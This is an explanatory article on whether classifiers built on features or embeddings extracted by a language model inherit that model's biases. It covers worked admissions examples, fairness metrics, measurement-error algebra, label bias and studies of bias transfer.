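# Does a simple classifier trained on features extracted by a language model inherit the model's biases?

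## What is a two-stage classifier, and what would it mean for it to inherit bias?

A two-stage classifier sorts texts in two steps. First, a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns each text into numbers called *features*. Then a much simpler model, most often logistic regression, uses the features to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a reviewer would admit an applicant. The language model is called the *extractor*, and the simpler model is called the *downstream classifier*.

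Inheritance is a question because people mostly cannot read the first step, although they can read the second. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2014) describes how an algorithm can "inherit the prejudices of prior decision makers" through the data it learns from. In a two-stage classifier, the extractor is another possible source of bias, because it has tendencies from its own training before the classifier is fitted to past decisions. "Bias" here means a systematic difference in treatment or error between groups of people, and *upstream bias* is bias already in the extractor.

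### A programme that screens 1,000 applications

Imagine a master's programme with 1,000 new applications, 500 from women and 500 from men. A language model reads each one and gives it three scores from 1 to 5: clarity of writing, quantitative preparation, and strength of the recommendation letters. This list, together with the scoring instructions, is the *rubric*. The programme also has its reviewers' decisions from earlier years, and it fits a logistic regression that predicts those decisions (shortlist or reject) from the three scores:

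$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3)}} \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + b_3x_3$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability that the reviewers would have shortlisted the applicant, and the *x*'s are the scores for clarity, preparation and letters. The left side of the second equation is the log-odds. Each coefficient is how much the log-odds change when its score goes up one point and the others stay the same, and *b*₀ sets the overall level.

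Suppose the fit gives *b*₀ = −8 and coefficients of 0.8 for clarity, 1.0 for preparation and 0.6 for letters. An extra point of clarity multiplies the odds by *e* to the power 0.8, about 2.2. An applicant with scores of 4, 3 and 4 has log-odds of 0.6 and a probability of 0.65. With a clarity score of 3 instead, the same applicant has log-odds of −0.2 and a probability of 0.45. If the programme shortlists everyone at 0.5 or above, it shortlists this applicant with a clarity score of 4 but not with a score of 3.

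The 0.8 measures how strongly the extractor's clarity scores were associated with the reviewers' approval in past years, not how much clear writing is worth, so it depends on both the scores and the approval.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) describes a real case close to this invented example. It used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 models extracted 396 features from the applications, including 335 from transcripts, such as grades in particular courses, 39 from recommendation letters, and 14 from essays, such as clarity of writing. A ridge regression, which is a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, then used these features to predict the score rather than a yes or no.

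### Readable features and embeddings

A *readable feature* has a stated meaning, and the extractor assigns its value. Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, gave a language model the abstract of a research article, explained in a sentence what methodological rigor means, and told it to answer "low", "medium" or "high". They did the same for novelty, grammar and other qualities. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, used ten yes-or-no statements per task instead. (Both designs are relatives of the concept bottleneck model, which forces every prediction through concepts that people can name.)

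An *embedding* is a long vector of numbers from inside a model, and its individual entries have no readable meaning. In *Improving text classification*, a Bank of England working paper, Buckmann and Hill (2025) put a sentence and a question about it into Llama 2 7B, a small open model. They then fitted a penalised logistic regression to the 4,096 numbers in the model's last layer, just before the step that picks a word, instead of using the model's answer. The formula is the one above with 4,096 coefficients.

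Some two-stage classifiers are hybrids. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite medical records into a tidy form, turned the rewritten text into embeddings, and fitted logistic regression to the embeddings.

The two kinds of features differ in how much information they pass to the classifier, which matters for bias. A rubric is meant to pass on only what its author listed, while an embedding also contains a great deal that nobody requested, and more than the model uses in its own answers. Over 17 sentence-classification tasks, Llama 2's direct answers were right 62% of the time on average, while Buckmann and Hill's regression on its embeddings reached 80% after 100 labelled examples.

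### Why people build them

Cost is one reason to use a two-stage classifier, though it holds better for some designs than for others. Balek and colleagues paid OpenAI between $0.72 and $3.26 per dataset to fill in the features for thousands of texts. But the extractor still has to read every new case, so Butler and colleagues count one model call per case, the same as asking the model for a verdict directly. Designs save more when they use a small local model, which also keeps private text on site, or when a language model writes an extraction script once and the script then processes each case, as in Demirel and colleagues' work.

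A better reason to use a two-stage classifier is a small training set. A programme with a few hundred past decisions cannot train a large network on them. Demirel and colleagues tested 15 clinical prediction tasks with as few as ten patients per class. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (guessing gives 0.5). Records in a standard template gave 0.65, and free-form summaries that included the language model's own view of the risk gave 0.70. The baselines, including a medical model pretrained on 2.57 million patients, scored near 0.60.

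They then stripped the interpretive language out of the summaries. That hurt when labels were few and made almost no difference with the full training data. So the fewer labels a system has, the more of its accuracy comes from the language model's own reading of the evidence. I.e., small projects, which have the most to gain from an extractor, also rely most on its judgement, and a biased judgement would have the most room there. (The experiment itself did not compare groups of patients.)

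Two-stage classifiers are also used because people can inspect their features. According to *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), a decision-maker wants an overall score that splits into scores on named features. In Butler and colleagues' credit model, the feature with the largest weight, out of ten, was whether the applicant used more than 40% of their revolving credit, which a credit officer can check against the file. Such features also suit lenders in the United States, who must by law give reasons for refusing credit.

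This approach sometimes lowers accuracy a little and sometimes raises it. Balek and colleagues predicted whether coronavirus papers would have an above-median citation rate, and were right 59.7% of the time with 62 readable features, compared with 62.5% with a 768-number embedding. For experts' grades of Czech research articles, on a five-point scale, the figures were 35.5% and 40.8%. These results come from gradient boosting, which uses a large collection of decision trees, so the downstream model was not very simple. Buckmann and Hill's classifier reached 80%, compared with 77% for GPT-4's direct answers, although both of their models are now several generations old.

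In the newest comparison, Butler and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract features. Logistic regression on those features averaged 63.8% over three tasks, while the model's direct verdicts averaged 59.7%. The direct verdicts did better on news topics, with 89.7% against 81.3%. On credit risk, they scored 50.7%, about the same as chance, while the two-stage classifier scored 69.0%. Each test split had only 100 cases, so the smaller differences deserve little weight, but the credit risk gap is hard to attribute to luck.

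### Four places where bias can enter

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) sorts machine learning biases by the stage at which they arise, and it groups the choice and measurement of features and labels under measurement bias. For a two-stage classifier, it makes sense to split that category because different parties are responsible for its parts.

Someone has to choose the features. Suppose the women in the pool have done more public service than the men, and the reviewers value public service, but the rubric doesn't include it. Even if every score is correct, the system will miss one of the women's strengths. A language model may also choose the features. In one of their two workflows, Balek and colleagues had GPT-4o propose features based on 40 rows of data, and Butler and colleagues had the extractor write and revise its own rubric. Isley and colleagues developed theirs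 with the admissions staff.

Bias can also enter through the feature values. The extractor may give an essay a 3 for clarity when it would have given the same essay a 4 under another name. *Differential error* is feature error whose average or spread differs between groups. Even when groups aren't being compared, a feature's values may not measure what its label describes. Balek and colleagues compared Llama 2's "grammar" feature with an ordinary grammar checker and found a correlation of only 0.14. The Llama feature correlated with the experts' grades (0.22), but the checker's score did not. Either Llama 2 detected errors that the checker missed, or its "grammar" feature reflected something else about the abstracts.

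The training labels come from the reviewers' past decisions. If the reviewers shortlisted men more readily than equally good women, a classifier that predicts their decisions well will do the same. This *label bias* comes from the reviewers, not the language model, so a flawless extractor would not remove it. Isley and colleagues mention a well-known health care algorithm that predicted patients' future spending as a stand-in for their needs. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so the stand-in put Black patients at a disadvantage.

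Finally, bias can enter through the weights and the threshold. Isley and colleagues point out that labels biased against women can push down the weight on a legitimate feature, such as public service, if women have more of it. A single set of weights can also fit one group worse than another. As for the threshold, if many of the women have probabilities between 0.45 and 0.50, a cutoff at 0.50 rejects everyone in that range, and lowering it to 0.45 shortlists them without any change in their scores.

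### Measuring a gap

Suppose that in the system's first year the reviewers also read all 1,000 applications themselves, so that the programme can compare.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 500 | 500 |
| Favoured by the reviewers | 100 | 150 |
| Shortlisted by the classifier | 100 | 150 |
| Shortlisted, among those the reviewers favoured | 60 of 100 (60%) | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Shortlisted, among those the reviewers rejected | 40 of 400 (10%) | 30 of 350 (8.6%) |

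The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between groups in the rate of favourable predictions. The classifier shortlists 20% of the women and 30% of the men, so the gap is 10 percentage points. Calculating it does not require the reviewers' decisions.

The *equalized odds gap* does need them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call a predictor fair in this sense if, among people with the same true outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group:

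$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

*A* is the group, *Y* is the outcome and *Ŷ* is the prediction. When *y* = 1, the equation compares true positive rates, which here are 60% and 80%, a gap of 20 points. When *y* = 0, it compares false positive rates, which are 10% and 8.6%, a gap of 1.4 points. Analysts who want a single figure usually take the larger gap.

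The two measures can disagree. A classifier that copied the reviewers exactly would also shortlist 100 women and 150 men, so its demographic parity gap would still be 10 points, but its equalized odds gap would be zero. This difference is intentional. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) explains that when groups differ in how often the outcome is positive, demographic parity rules out even a perfect predictor, while equalized odds does not.

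Equalized odds is a reasonable measure if *Y* is the truth, but in the example *Y* is what some reviewers decided. If they favoured men, the classifier has an equalized odds gap of zero because it reproduces their favouritism exactly. Demographic parity would show the 10-point difference, but it does not distinguish favouritism from a real difference in qualifications.

A *counterfactual test* takes another route: change only the signals of group membership in an input, and measure how the output changes. Social scientists have done this for decades with job applications, sending employers the same résumé under different names. Isley and colleagues write it as

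$$\text{bias}_T(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(T(X,m)) - h(T(X,f))\right]$$

where *h* is the whole system, *X* an application, and *T* the operation that rewrites it to look as if it came from a man (*m*) or a woman (*f*). Take the applicant with scores of 4, 3 and 4. If her application gets a 4 for clarity under a man's name and a 3 under a woman's, the test gives 0.65 − 0.45 = 0.20 for her. Over all 1,000 applications the averages might be 0.27 and 0.24, a result of 0.03.

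The test needs no labels, so reviewers' biases cannot make it inaccurate. It covers only the signals that *T* changes, and no rewriting changes every signal. Isley and colleagues went well beyond names and pronouns, also changing words like "daughter" and "waitress" and membership of fraternities and sororities.

### Isolate, transmit or conceal

There are three candidate answers to the question of inheritance.

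The second stage might isolate the decision from bias in the extractor, because only a few numbers pass from the extractor to the regression, and the regression's weights come from past decisions rather than the extractor's own verdicts. This seems to have happened in Butler and colleagues' credit task. Asked directly, Claude Haiku 4.5 called about four in five applicants "at risk" in a test set where half were. The regression on features from the same model did not lean this way. What they call bias here is a tendency towards one answer, not a difference between groups of people. The features were also mostly checks of a number against a limit, which require little judgment from the extractor, whereas rating clarity of writing requires more. If isolation holds more widely, swapping names should change the model's direct verdicts but leave the two-stage predictions about the same.

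The second stage might instead *transmit* the bias. Swapping the name changes the clarity score, the coefficient of 0.8 converts that change into a change in log-odds, and the decision shifts accordingly. The same system might isolate bias when the extractor copies a grade from a transcript and transmit it when the extractor rates the warmth of a letter.

Finally, the classifier may *conceal* the bias, meaning that it transmits the bias and also makes it harder to notice. The programme's coefficient table lists clarity, preparation and letters, but not gender. All three weights are positive, and any admissions officer could defend them. An applicant who lost a point because of her name will get "clarity of writing: 3" as the reason for her rejection, and the arithmetic behind it will be correct. To find out whether this happens, an auditor has to compare the bias people notice when they read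 the coefficients and reasons with the bias a counterfactual test of the whole system finds.

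## How does an error in one extracted feature reach the final decision?

In a linear score, an error in one feature reaches the total multiplied by that feature's weight. Write the value that the extractor gives feature *j* as a true value plus an error, *x*ⱼ = *z*ⱼ + *e*ⱼ. The true value is the score a careful, impartial reader would give under the same rubric. (For clarity of writing that is an idealisation, since careful readers disagree.) The score, which in logistic regression is the log-odds, is then

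$$s = b_0 + \sum_j b_j z_j + \sum_j b_j e_j$$

Take the average for each of two groups, A and B, and subtract:

$$\mathbb{E}[s \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[s \mid B] = \underbrace{\sum_j b_j\big(\mathbb{E}[z_j \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid B]\big)}_{\text{true differences}} + \underbrace{\sum_j b_j\big(\mathbb{E}[e_j \mid A] - \mathbb{E}[e_j \mid B]\big)}_{\text{differences in average error}}$$

Suppose the master's programme's extractor underrates women's clarity by a quarter of a point on average and makes no other errors. Clarity has a weight of 0.8, so this lowers women's log-odds by 0.2 on average. Errors in different features can also offset each other, so a system can have a biased feature but no overall gap between groups.

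The formula treats the weights as fixed, but the classifier learns them from the same flawed scores. If it learned to discount the error, the error would not affect the decision.

### A worked example

Suppose the programme has 500 applicants from group A and 500 from group B, and the extractor produces only one feature. True quality is normally distributed in both groups, with mean 0 and variance 1. The extractor scores group A correctly and underrates everyone in group B by 0.5. The training labels are fair, so each one equals the applicant's true quality. Random noise in the labels would not change the results. The downstream model is a linear regression, which keeps the arithmetic exact. Logistic regression behaves similarly, with slightly different numbers.

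The slope of a regression with one feature is the covariance of feature and label divided by the variance of the feature. The covariance is 1, because the extractor's error has nothing to do with true quality. The variance is a little more than 1: half the applicants have an error of 0 and half an error of −0.5, and this adds 0.25² = 0.0625. So

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\text{Cov}(x,y)}{\text{Var}(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.0625} \approx 0.94$$

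The groups' average predictions differ by 0.94 × 0.5, or about 0.47, so training has removed 0.03 of the original 0.5. With a fitted intercept of about 0.24, the model overrates group A by 0.24 on average and underrates group B by the same amount. Its average error over all applicants is zero.

Training removes so little because the regression has only one number per applicant. Among applicants with a score of 1.0, those from group A have a true quality of 1.0 and those from group B have 1.5, but the regression gives both the same prediction, 1.18. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited data.

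If the programme admits the top 20% of applicants by extracted score, the cutoff is about 0.62, and the programme admits 134 people from group A (27%) and 66 from group B (13%). Without the error, it would admit everyone with a true quality above 0.84, which is 100 people from each group. The error therefore moves 34 places from B to A. Among applicants whose true quality is in the top fifth, the programme admits everyone from A but only 66% from B, so the true positive rates differ by 34 points.

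With a single feature, any positive slope ranks the applicants in the same order, so training can't change who gets in.

With several features, training could shift weight from the flawed feature to a better one, but this does little for overall accuracy, which is all that the regression optimises. If we add a second feature that measures the same quality and treats the groups alike but contains random noise with variance 1, the regression gives it a weight of 0.06 and the biased feature 0.89, and the gap is still 0.44. The biased feature keeps most of the weight because a shift of half a standard deviation against one group reduces overall accuracy much less than the second feature's noise does.

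### Errors that hit everyone equally

If the extractor underrated all applicants by 0.5, the regression would fit a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.5, and every prediction would be correct. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) shows this in a simulation that predicts students' performance from scores for how specific their goals are. Raising every score by one unit changed the intercept but left the estimated slope at 0.49, close to the true value of 0.50.

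Language models often grade more harshly than people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three language models' scores with human ratings of the same texts. On six of seven datasets with ordered scales, all three models gave lower scores on average than the human raters. A classifier's fitted intercept offsets this harshness as long as it is the same for everyone.

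The classifier adjusts only for the harshness of the extractor that produced its training data. If the programme later switches to a harsher model and keeps its cutoff at a probability of 0.5, it will reject more people from every group. The new model may also treat the groups differently. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes choosing a language model for annotation as implicitly choosing an error profile, and shows that estimates built on the annotations depend on that choice.

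### Information about the group can correct the error or reproduce it

Suppose the classifier in the worked example also has a feature that reveals the group perfectly. With fair labels, group B applicants do better than their scores predict by exactly 0.5, so the regression gives membership of B a weight of +0.5 and the gap disappears. A weaker proxy, with a correlation of 0.7 with group membership, cuts the gap from 0.47 to about 0.25. Including a feature that reveals the group can therefore make the system fair, even though many people would want to delete it.

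A feature that reveals an applicant's group can also let the classifier copy bias from past decisions. Suppose the extractor is accurate but past reviewers underrated group B by 0.5. A classifier that can't tell the groups apart gives equally good applicants equal predictions, because its features give it no way to copy the reviewers' bias. But if a feature reveals the group, the regression gives membership of B a weight of −0.5 and reproduces the bias in full.

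The table gives the gap between the groups' average predictions in each situation. The true gap is always zero.

| | Features do not reveal the group | Features reveal the group |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor underrates B by 0.5, labels fair | 0.47 | 0 |
| Extractor accurate, labels underrate B by 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Both underrate B by 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the features reveal the group, the gap equals the bias in the labels regardless of the extractor; otherwise, it comes almost entirely from the extractor. In this example, group information therefore narrows the gap if the labels are less biased than the scores and widens it if the labels are more biased.

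Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) prove a more general version in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*. Their example is a model that predicts future arrests as a stand-in for future crime. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, and so is less likely to offend again, but is still more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests that uses neighbourhood as a feature therefore gives the higher risk score to the person less likely to offend.

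Their rule is to leave out a feature if, with the other features held fixed, its correlations with the recorded label and the true outcome have opposite signs. They show that extra information generally helps if the labels differ from the truth only by independent noise. The problem with the rule is that someone who could check the correlation with the true outcome would usually not need the recorded label as a stand-in.

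Experiments on tabular data, with no language model involved, fit the middle row of the table. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some or all of a disadvantaged group's favourable training labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. In an income dataset, the other features predicted gender very well (AUROC 0.93). Changing 20% of women's favourable labels widened the gap in true positive rates for logistic regression from 8 points to 21, and changing all of them widened it to 55. In an employment dataset, where the other features predicted race poorly (AUROC 0.68), the gap started at 5 points, stayed at 5 with 20% of the favourable labels changed, and rose to 9 with all of them changed. The effect of the biased labels weakened as the researchers removed the strongest proxies one at a time.

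### When the labels share the extractor's error

The bottom row of the table is the worst case for an auditor, because the reviewers and the extractor both underrate group B by 0.5, so the extracted score equals the label for every applicant. The regression fits a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0, predicts every label correctly, and has an equalized odds gap of zero. The programme still admits 27% of group A and 13% of group B, but anyone who treats the labels as the truth will conclude that A had better applicants. Adding group membership as a feature does not change the predictions, because they already match the labels.

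Projects can create this situation by accident. A programme without enough past decisions might ask a language model to label a few thousand applications and then train its classifier on those labels. If the same model also extracts the features and underrates the clarity of an essay from group B, it will probably underrate the application in its label too, for the same reason. The agreement between features and labels will then look like evidence that the features are accurate.

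*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) shows algebraically how errors in a model's labels can bias a regression even when they average to zero. If the labels are too high by δ/2 for one group and too low by δ/2 for another group of equal size, the average error is zero, but a regression of the labels on group membership gives a coefficient that is off by δ. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024), which trained supervised classifiers on labels from GPT-4, warns that the classifiers will not mitigate bias in those labels and could magnify it.

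Using one model for the features and another for the labels is only a partial fix, because different models make the same mistakes to a large extent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. The team also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The errors of two models from different companies, each of average accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation must come from the human ratings, since a mistake in a human rating makes both models appear wrong in the same way. More accurate models had more similar errors, so using a more accurate second model may not help.

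In 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch also found shared errors when they compared their three language models with Jev, a cheaper classifier that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. When Jev gave a wrong answer with high confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts matched it, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Neither study measured whether the shared errors fall more heavily on one group of people. Still, using a second model to catch the first one's bias depends on the two models making independent errors, which neither study found.

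### Classical and differential error

Statisticians worked out much of this long before language models. *Classical* measurement error has a mean of zero and is independent of the true value and of everything else in the analysis. With one feature, it shrinks the slope towards zero:

$$\hat{b} = \frac{\text{Var}(z)}{\text{Var}(z) + \text{Var}(u)}\, b$$

where *u* is the error. In the simulation by Fang and colleagues, random error in the goal scores cut the slope from 0.49 to 0.29. The 0.94 in the worked example comes from the same formula, with 0.0625 as the error variance. As far as the slope is concerned, a systematic shift against half the applicants looks like a very small amount of random noise, which is why a coefficient table gives almost no hint of it.

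Classical error can strengthen relationships as well as weaken them. *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* lists the belief that it can only weaken them as a common misperception, and Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, found both underestimates and overestimates in three studies of cardiovascular risk. This happens because correlated features pick up each other's weight. Suppose only clarity of writing matters to the reviewers, and the strength of the letters has a correlation of 0.5 with clarity. With accurate scores, the weights are 1 for clarity and 0 for letters. If the clarity scores contain random error with variance 1, the weights become 0.43 and 0.29. The letters now count towards admission although no reviewer cared about them, so if one group tends to get weaker letters, noise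 in the clarity scores puts that group at a disadvantage.

Classical error can also affect groups differently when it is the same for everyone. Khani and Liang (2019), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, prove that it does so whenever the groups differ in average true quality, even with unlimited data and correct labels. Suppose group A is truly better by 0.5 on average, and everyone's score contains random error with variance 1. The regression pulls all predictions towards the overall mean and shrinks the gap to about 0.26, so it underrates group A. Adding group membership restores the full 0.5. But two applicants with the same true quality, one from each group, now get predictions that differ by 0.25 on average, because the model fills in what the noisy score leaves out with the average of the applicant's group. Khani and Liang show that this trade-off is general: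 with noisy features, group membership removes the average error for each group at the price of treating equal people differently. (In the worked example there was no such price, since the error was an exact shift.)

Epidemiologists call an error *differential* if it depends on the outcome, as when people who have fallen ill remember their diet differently (*A toolkit for measurement error correction, with a focus on nutritional epidemiology*). An error can differ between groups without being differential in this sense. In the worked example with fair labels, the extractor's error differs between groups but is unrelated to the label among applicants of the same true quality, so an epidemiologist would call it non-differential. If the labels are also biased against group B, the error does depend on the label, which makes it differential in the epidemiological sense too.

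Error that depends on the outcome can raise or lower a slope. With the extractor still underrating group B by 0.5, the slope is 0.94 if the labels are fair, 0.88 if they overrate B by 0.5, and 1.06 if they underrate B by 1. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that non-classical error from language models can reverse the sign of a coefficient.

A language model's errors are likely to be non-classical. Errors in yes-or-no features like those of Butler and colleagues must be, because a true "yes" can only turn into a "no", and vice versa, so the error always depends on the true value. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, make this point about categories in general and add that an accuracy above 90% is no protection. A feature that is correct for 95% of applicants might be correct for everyone in group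 A but for only 90% of group B.

*Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023) found errors of this kind when language models marked themes in interview transcripts. The models' mistakes were associated with characteristics of the interviewees, so some regressions of the themes on refugee status and on the gender of the eldest child gave misleading results. Those models are now old, but the mechanism doesn't depend on how good a model is overall. An analyst can't detect the problem from the scores alone and needs people to check a sample by hand.

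### When the extractor is only less precise for one group

Suppose the extractor's scores are exact for group A but contain random error with mean 0 and variance 1 for group B, perhaps because its training data included less writing like theirs. The average error is zero for both groups, so the formula at the start of this section gives a gap of zero.

The groups are still admitted at different rates, because noise spreads B's scores out and puts more of them at the top. A single cutoff that admits 20% of all applicants takes about 16% of A and 24% of B. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in a model where quality and noise are both normally distributed, a single cutoff favours the noisier group when fewer than half of the applicants get in and the other group when more than half do.

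The extractor's errors increase the number of group B applicants admitted but reduce the chances of the strongest ones. The programme admits 80% of the group A applicants who truly belong in the top fifth, but only about 64% of those from group B. Nearly half of the B applicants it admits don't belong in the top fifth. The demographic parity gap would suggest that the system favours B, even though misread essays keep out some of B's strong applicants.

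A classifier that knows each applicant's group and can fit a separate slope for each group makes things worse for these applicants. The best prediction for someone in group B is half their extracted score, because half of the variance in B's scores is noise. Ranking by this prediction reverses the admission rates, to 24% of A and 16% of B. It admits everyone from A who truly belongs in the top fifth, but only about half of those from B. It also yields the highest average quality, so a programme selecting only for quality would choose it. Admitting equal shares of both groups falls between this policy and the single cutoff, and Emelianov and colleagues show that it always gives a higher average quality than the single cutoff.

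### Thresholds and trees

Whether an error changes the decision depends on how close the applicant is to the cutoff. An error that lowers the log-odds by 0.47 takes one applicant's probability from 0.50 to 0.38, but another's only from 0.95 to 0.92. With a cutoff of 0.5, the first applicant may be rejected because of the error, while the second is still accepted.

A decision tree consists of cutoffs, such as "clarity is at least 4", so an error in a feature either sends an applicant down a different branch or has no effect. Trees can also use group information more easily. In the worked example, a tree that first splits on a proxy for the group could learn from fair labels to admit applicants from A with a score above 0.84 and applicants from B with a score above 0.34, which exactly corrects the extractor's error. If the labels were biased, it could just as easily learn separate cutoffs that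 harm B. Ceccon and colleagues found that biased labels also widened the gaps for random forests, which combine many trees.

Language models' scoring patterns make the position of a cutoff matter more. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites evidence that models' numeric answers cluster around a few values. In a study of clinical ratings, *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) found that models avoided the ends of the scale and pulled scores towards the middle. If the extractor only compresses the scale evenly, the classifier can compensate with a larger coefficient or a different split point. But if the extractor gives a 4 both to essays that deserve a 4 and to essays that deserve a 5, no classifier can separate them using that feature.

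Bunching also lets a small error move many people at once. Suppose 150 of the 500 applicants from group B deserve a 4 for clarity, another 150 deserve a 5, and a decision tree splits between 3 and 4. If the extractor gives 30 of the first 150 a 3, those 30 people go down the wrong branch. If it instead gives 30 of the second 150 a 4, nobody goes down the wrong branch. The average error for group B is 0.06 points in both cases.

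## Does a classifier trained on a model's embeddings inherit its biases?

Early researchers studied this question by *fine-tuning* language models, which means adding a classification layer and retraining the whole model on the new task. A two-stage classifier instead leaves the language model frozen. The researchers compared *intrinsic bias*, which appears in the language model itself (a stronger link from "nurse" to "she" than to "he", for example), with *extrinsic bias*, which appears in the finished classifier's predictions about people. Some found that intrinsic bias carried over into the classifier, and others found that it mostly did not.

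### The dispute over fine-tuned models

Jin, Barbieri and Kennedy (2021), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, found that classifiers do inherit a language model's biases. When they trained a model to be less biased before fine-tuning it on new tasks, the resulting classifiers were less biased than those built on an ordinary model. But Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), who studied older word embeddings that give each word a single fixed vector, found no reliable correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the systems that used them.

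Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named this idea the *bias transfer hypothesis* in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* and tested it on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. In one task, a classifier predicted people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. It was 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she". The researchers then tried to change this disparity by altering the language model before fine-tuning. They subtracted the directions associated with gender from its embeddings, added random noise to them, and finally replaced all the pretrained weights with random ones.

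The extrinsic bias barely changed. The figure for surgeons stayed at about 1.3 however much gender information was subtracted. Across the 28 occupations, the biases of the pretrained model and the randomly initialised one were correlated at 0.93. A randomly initialised model has no bias from pretraining to inherit, so the training biographies must have been enough to produce the pattern. The share of women's biographies in an occupation also predicted the classifier's bias much better than RoBERTa's intrinsic bias did.

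The language model had a slightly larger effect in a second task, detecting toxic comments. When RoBERTa associated a group with negative words one standard deviation more strongly, the classifier flagged harmless comments mentioning that group as toxic 3.7% more often. A 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group in the training data was associated with a 6.3% increase in these errors.

*On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun et al., 2022) compared 19 language models on several standard tests of intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Most correlations between the two were weak, and some were negative.

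### Why the studies disagreed

Cao and colleagues looked for explanations in the tests themselves. One intrinsic test measured how closely words for a group sat to pleasant and unpleasant words, while the extrinsic test it was supposed to predict measured how toxic the generated text was. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones, the correlation for gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91. (This result rests on only about a dozen models, because some of the 19 could not generate text.)

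The test data were also noisy. Some of the prompts about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped material, and filtering them out changed one correlation from −0.42 to 0.11. But most correlations stayed weak even after these corrections, so poor measurement can't be the whole explanation.

Fine-tuning itself is another likely reason. It changes the language model's weights, so the new training data can overwrite what the model learned before, and Steed and colleagues concluded that this happens to some extent. If so, their result is weak evidence about a two-stage classifier, whose feature extractor never changes.

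Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) reassessed the dispute in *Bias after Prompting*. To avoid both problems, they kept the model's weights fixed and used one measure for both kinds of bias. Each test sentence contained two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to choose which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they recorded how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They calculated this once from the probabilities the model gave to each continuation of the sentence, and once from its answers to multiple-choice questions.

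The two sets of results had a correlation of at least 0.94 across 40 occupations in all four main models, which came from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families. On a different test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

A high correlation means that the pattern of bias survived, but the amount of bias can still change. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions, although the correlation was still 0.94. More importantly, prompting involves no new training labels, while a two-stage classifier learns from labels that might correct the bias or add to it. *Bias after Prompting* refutes the general claim that intrinsic bias doesn't matter downstream, but it can't show how much bias a regression on embeddings would inherit.

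### When only the last layer is new

The closest match to a two-stage classifier in this older literature comes from image recognition. In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) introduced a bias into an image model and then tried to train it away. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained a model on the altered collection. They then froze the model, replaced its last layer with a new one, and trained only that layer on other image collections, which is the same as fitting a linear classifier to frozen embeddings.

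None of the new training pictures contained a yellow square. Yet the new classifiers made more mistakes on test pictures with added squares than classifiers built on a model trained without the squares. Retraining every layer weakened the effect but did not remove it.

They also tried balancing the new training data by adding squares at random to pictures of every class, so that a square no longer predicted the class. Retraining all the layers on this data removed the bias, but retraining only the last layer left some of it.

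In a similar experiment, the researchers trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using the faces of 4,000 old men, 1,000 old women, 1,000 young men and 4,000 young women. They then retrained the last layer on faces balanced by gender and age. The classifier still tended to call men old and women young.

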